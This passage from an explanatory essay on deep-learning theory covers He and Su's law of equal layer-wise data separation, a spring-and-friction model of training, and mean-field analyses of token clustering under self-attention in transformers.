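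The law holds under rather narrow conditions. He and Su trained each network at five or seven learning rates and kept the rate that gave the best fit to the law. The main experiments used 1,000 small images. The law disappeared without batch normalisation. In residual networks it held from block to block rather than from layer to layer, and it was less clear in an 18-layer one. It also failed for the language model BERT. The ratio $\rho$ has to be measured, since it varies with the depth, the data and the length of training.

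He and Su show that equal progress has one advantage: for any number of layers, it minimises the damage from a disturbance that affects every layer equally. Suppose that two layers together reduce $D$ to 4 per cent, and that a disturbance raises each layer's factor by 0.01. If both factors are 0.2, the result becomes $0.21^2 = 0.0441$, which is 10 per cent worse. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, it becomes 0.0451, which is 13 per cent worse. This is a minimum principle, but nothing in the loss rewards that kind of robustness, and He and Su concede that equal disturbances in every layer are improbable. The advantage is a reason to want the law, but why training produces it is still an open question.

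In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue that separating the classes too much can lead to overfitting, because features that generalise keep them somewhat entangled. He and Su compared two networks with similar training accuracy and found that the one that followed the law had higher test accuracy (23.9 versus 19.7 per cent). But they also report networks that perform well without following it.

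Researchers described a counterpart in language models in 2024. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the next token from the model's internal vectors, and recorded the fraction of the variance it failed to explain. This fraction fell by roughly the same factor in every layer, in models that included GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. This result also calls for caution, because the researchers usually showed, for each model, the text collection with the best fit. Their measure uses the index numbers that tokens have in the vocabulary, and the regularity did not appear with the alternatives they tried.

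### Springs and friction

Cheng Shi, Liming Pan and Ivan Dokmanić use a mechanical model to explain why separation improves evenly from layer to layer in some networks and unevenly in others. The model is a chain of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed, and training pulls on the other, which represents the output. The stretch of each spring represents how much one layer improves the separation. Nonlinearity acts as friction between the blocks and the floor, and the randomness of training shakes the chain.

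Suppose four springs of stiffness one connect a row of blocks, with a tension of 10 at the pulled end. If friction on each block takes up 2 units of force, a slow pull leaves the springs stretched by 10, 8, 6 and 4, so the layers nearest the output contribute most to separating the data. Enough shaking frees the blocks, and the same total stretch spreads evenly, to 7 per spring. This arrangement has the lowest elastic energy, 98 compared with 108. The University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* illustrates the same effect with a folding ruler, which opens evenly when pulled fast and shaken a little.

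In this picture, equal separation comes from balancing noise against nonlinearity. That fits He and Su's procedure, because they chose the learning rate, which affects the noise, for how evenly the layers separated the data. Shi calls the agreement between the mechanical model and real networks "almost uncanny", but the model is still an analogy. It reproduces which layers learn most as noise and nonlinearity vary, without identifying the springs or the friction with particular parts of a network. When the university published its account, the group had not yet applied the method to large language models.

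### Tokens that attract one another

In a transformer the points don't move independently, because attention lets each token draw on the others. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat the tokens as interacting particles. The simplest model of this kind, which *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) studies, keeps them on a sphere, since layer normalisation fixes their length. It has one attention head, no other layers, and identity matrices for weights at every depth. Token $x_i$ then moves according to

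$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}\right),$$

where $P_i$ removes the part that would take the token off the sphere. A large $\beta$ makes each token attend mostly to those closest to it. Now consider, for $n$ tokens, the energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}.$$

Its slope with respect to $x_i$ is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}x_j$, which is a positive multiple of the expression in the large brackets. So the tokens always move in a direction that increases the energy. The energy is highest when every $x_i\cdot x_j$ equals one, meaning all tokens sit at a single point. In three or more dimensions they typically end up there for any $\beta$, and *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* proves that they converge exponentially fast if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.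 *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) treats the limit of infinitely many tokens.

With general weights, attention depends on the product $A = Q^\top K$, which sets how strongly tokens attend to one another, and on a matrix $B$, which sets what they pass on. Token $x_i$ is then drawn towards $\sum_j e^{\beta x_i\cdot Ax_j}Bx_j$. If $A$ is symmetric and $B$ is a positive multiple of it, this motion increases the corresponding energy. If $B$ is a negative multiple, the motion decreases the energy, and with $A$ equal to the identity the tokens repel one another. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) makes the gradient-flow picture rigorous, but proves convergence to stationary states only along subsequences of times. For weights that do not change with depth, Geshkovski and colleagues show that the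 limiting shape depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix and that the positions of the clusters depend on the initial tokens.

Trained models generally don't meet the conditions. In a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096, $A$ has rank at most 128, so it can't be the identity. Symmetry would require any two tokens to give each other equal scores, and there is no general reason for training to produce that. Most models also have different weights in each layer (ALBERT, which reuses one set, is an exception), many heads, and feedforward layers between the attention layers. In models that generate text, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attraction isn't mutual. The simple energy argument then fails, but the tokens may still cluster. For example, with two tokens and identity weights, the first stays where it is and the second moves towards it.

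Even where the conditions hold, clustering may take far more layers than any model has. If two tokens are at right angles, the angle between them shrinks at a rate of $2/(e^\beta + 1)$, which is 31 degrees per unit of time for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.005 degrees for $\beta = 10$. If one layer counts as one unit of time, 100 layers would bring the tokens half a degree closer when $\beta = 10$. The pull is stronger when there are more tokens. Among 1,000 tokens at right angles to one another, with $\beta = 10$, each gives 4 per cent of its attention to the others combined.

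The intermediate stages are probably more relevant to real models. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes long-lived states with several clusters, and shows that the common normalisation schemes change how fast the tokens contract. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) starts from almost uniformly scattered tokens and proves that $\beta$ determines the structure that emerges. For tokens on a circle, a ripple with $k$ peaks grows at a rate proportional to $k^2I_k(\beta)$, where $I_k$ is a modified Bessel function. The fastest-growing ripple has one peak at $\beta = 1$, three at $\beta = 5$ and four at $\beta = 10$.

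A working language model has to avoid the energy's maximum, where all the tokens sit at one point. The model predicts the next word from each token's final position, so at the maximum it would make the same prediction everywhere in the text. Either the trained weights must prevent complete clustering, or the model must stop well before it. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) examines the first possibility.

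### Different functions under one law

In *Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*, Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) looked for a conserved quantity in 20 open language models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They tracked how each model's internal state changed from one token to the next, rather than from layer to layer. An energy-like quantity, which combines the speed of this change with the model's certainty about the next token, stayed nearly constant. But it varied less in models with random weights than in trained ones. Whatever keeps it constant was therefore present before training, and only departures from constancy could reflect what training added.

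The regularity in next-token prediction does come from training, but it also holds in Mamba, which has no attention layers, so two models can make the same steady progress by different computations. I would therefore not conclude from this regularity, as He and Su do, that a few neurons in a single layer are unlikely to explain a prediction because every layer makes an equal, small contribution.

 

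The fuzziness $D$ is an average over the whole training set, so one layer may still contain the decisive step for a particular input. In the network for modular addition, the first layer places the numbers on circles and later layers add the angles. A measure of overall progress would not distinguish these operations.

Simon and colleagues accept a limit of this kind for learning mechanics, noting that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. A coarse law can still show what a network discards. If the last layer has collapsed completely, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs gives every dog in its training set the same features, so nothing computed from that layer can tell a poodle from a terrier. Researchers who study this collapse told AIhub that it is slower on new images, so some of these differences may survive there. Someone who wants to reuse the network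 to recognise breeds would still do better to try an earlier layer first.
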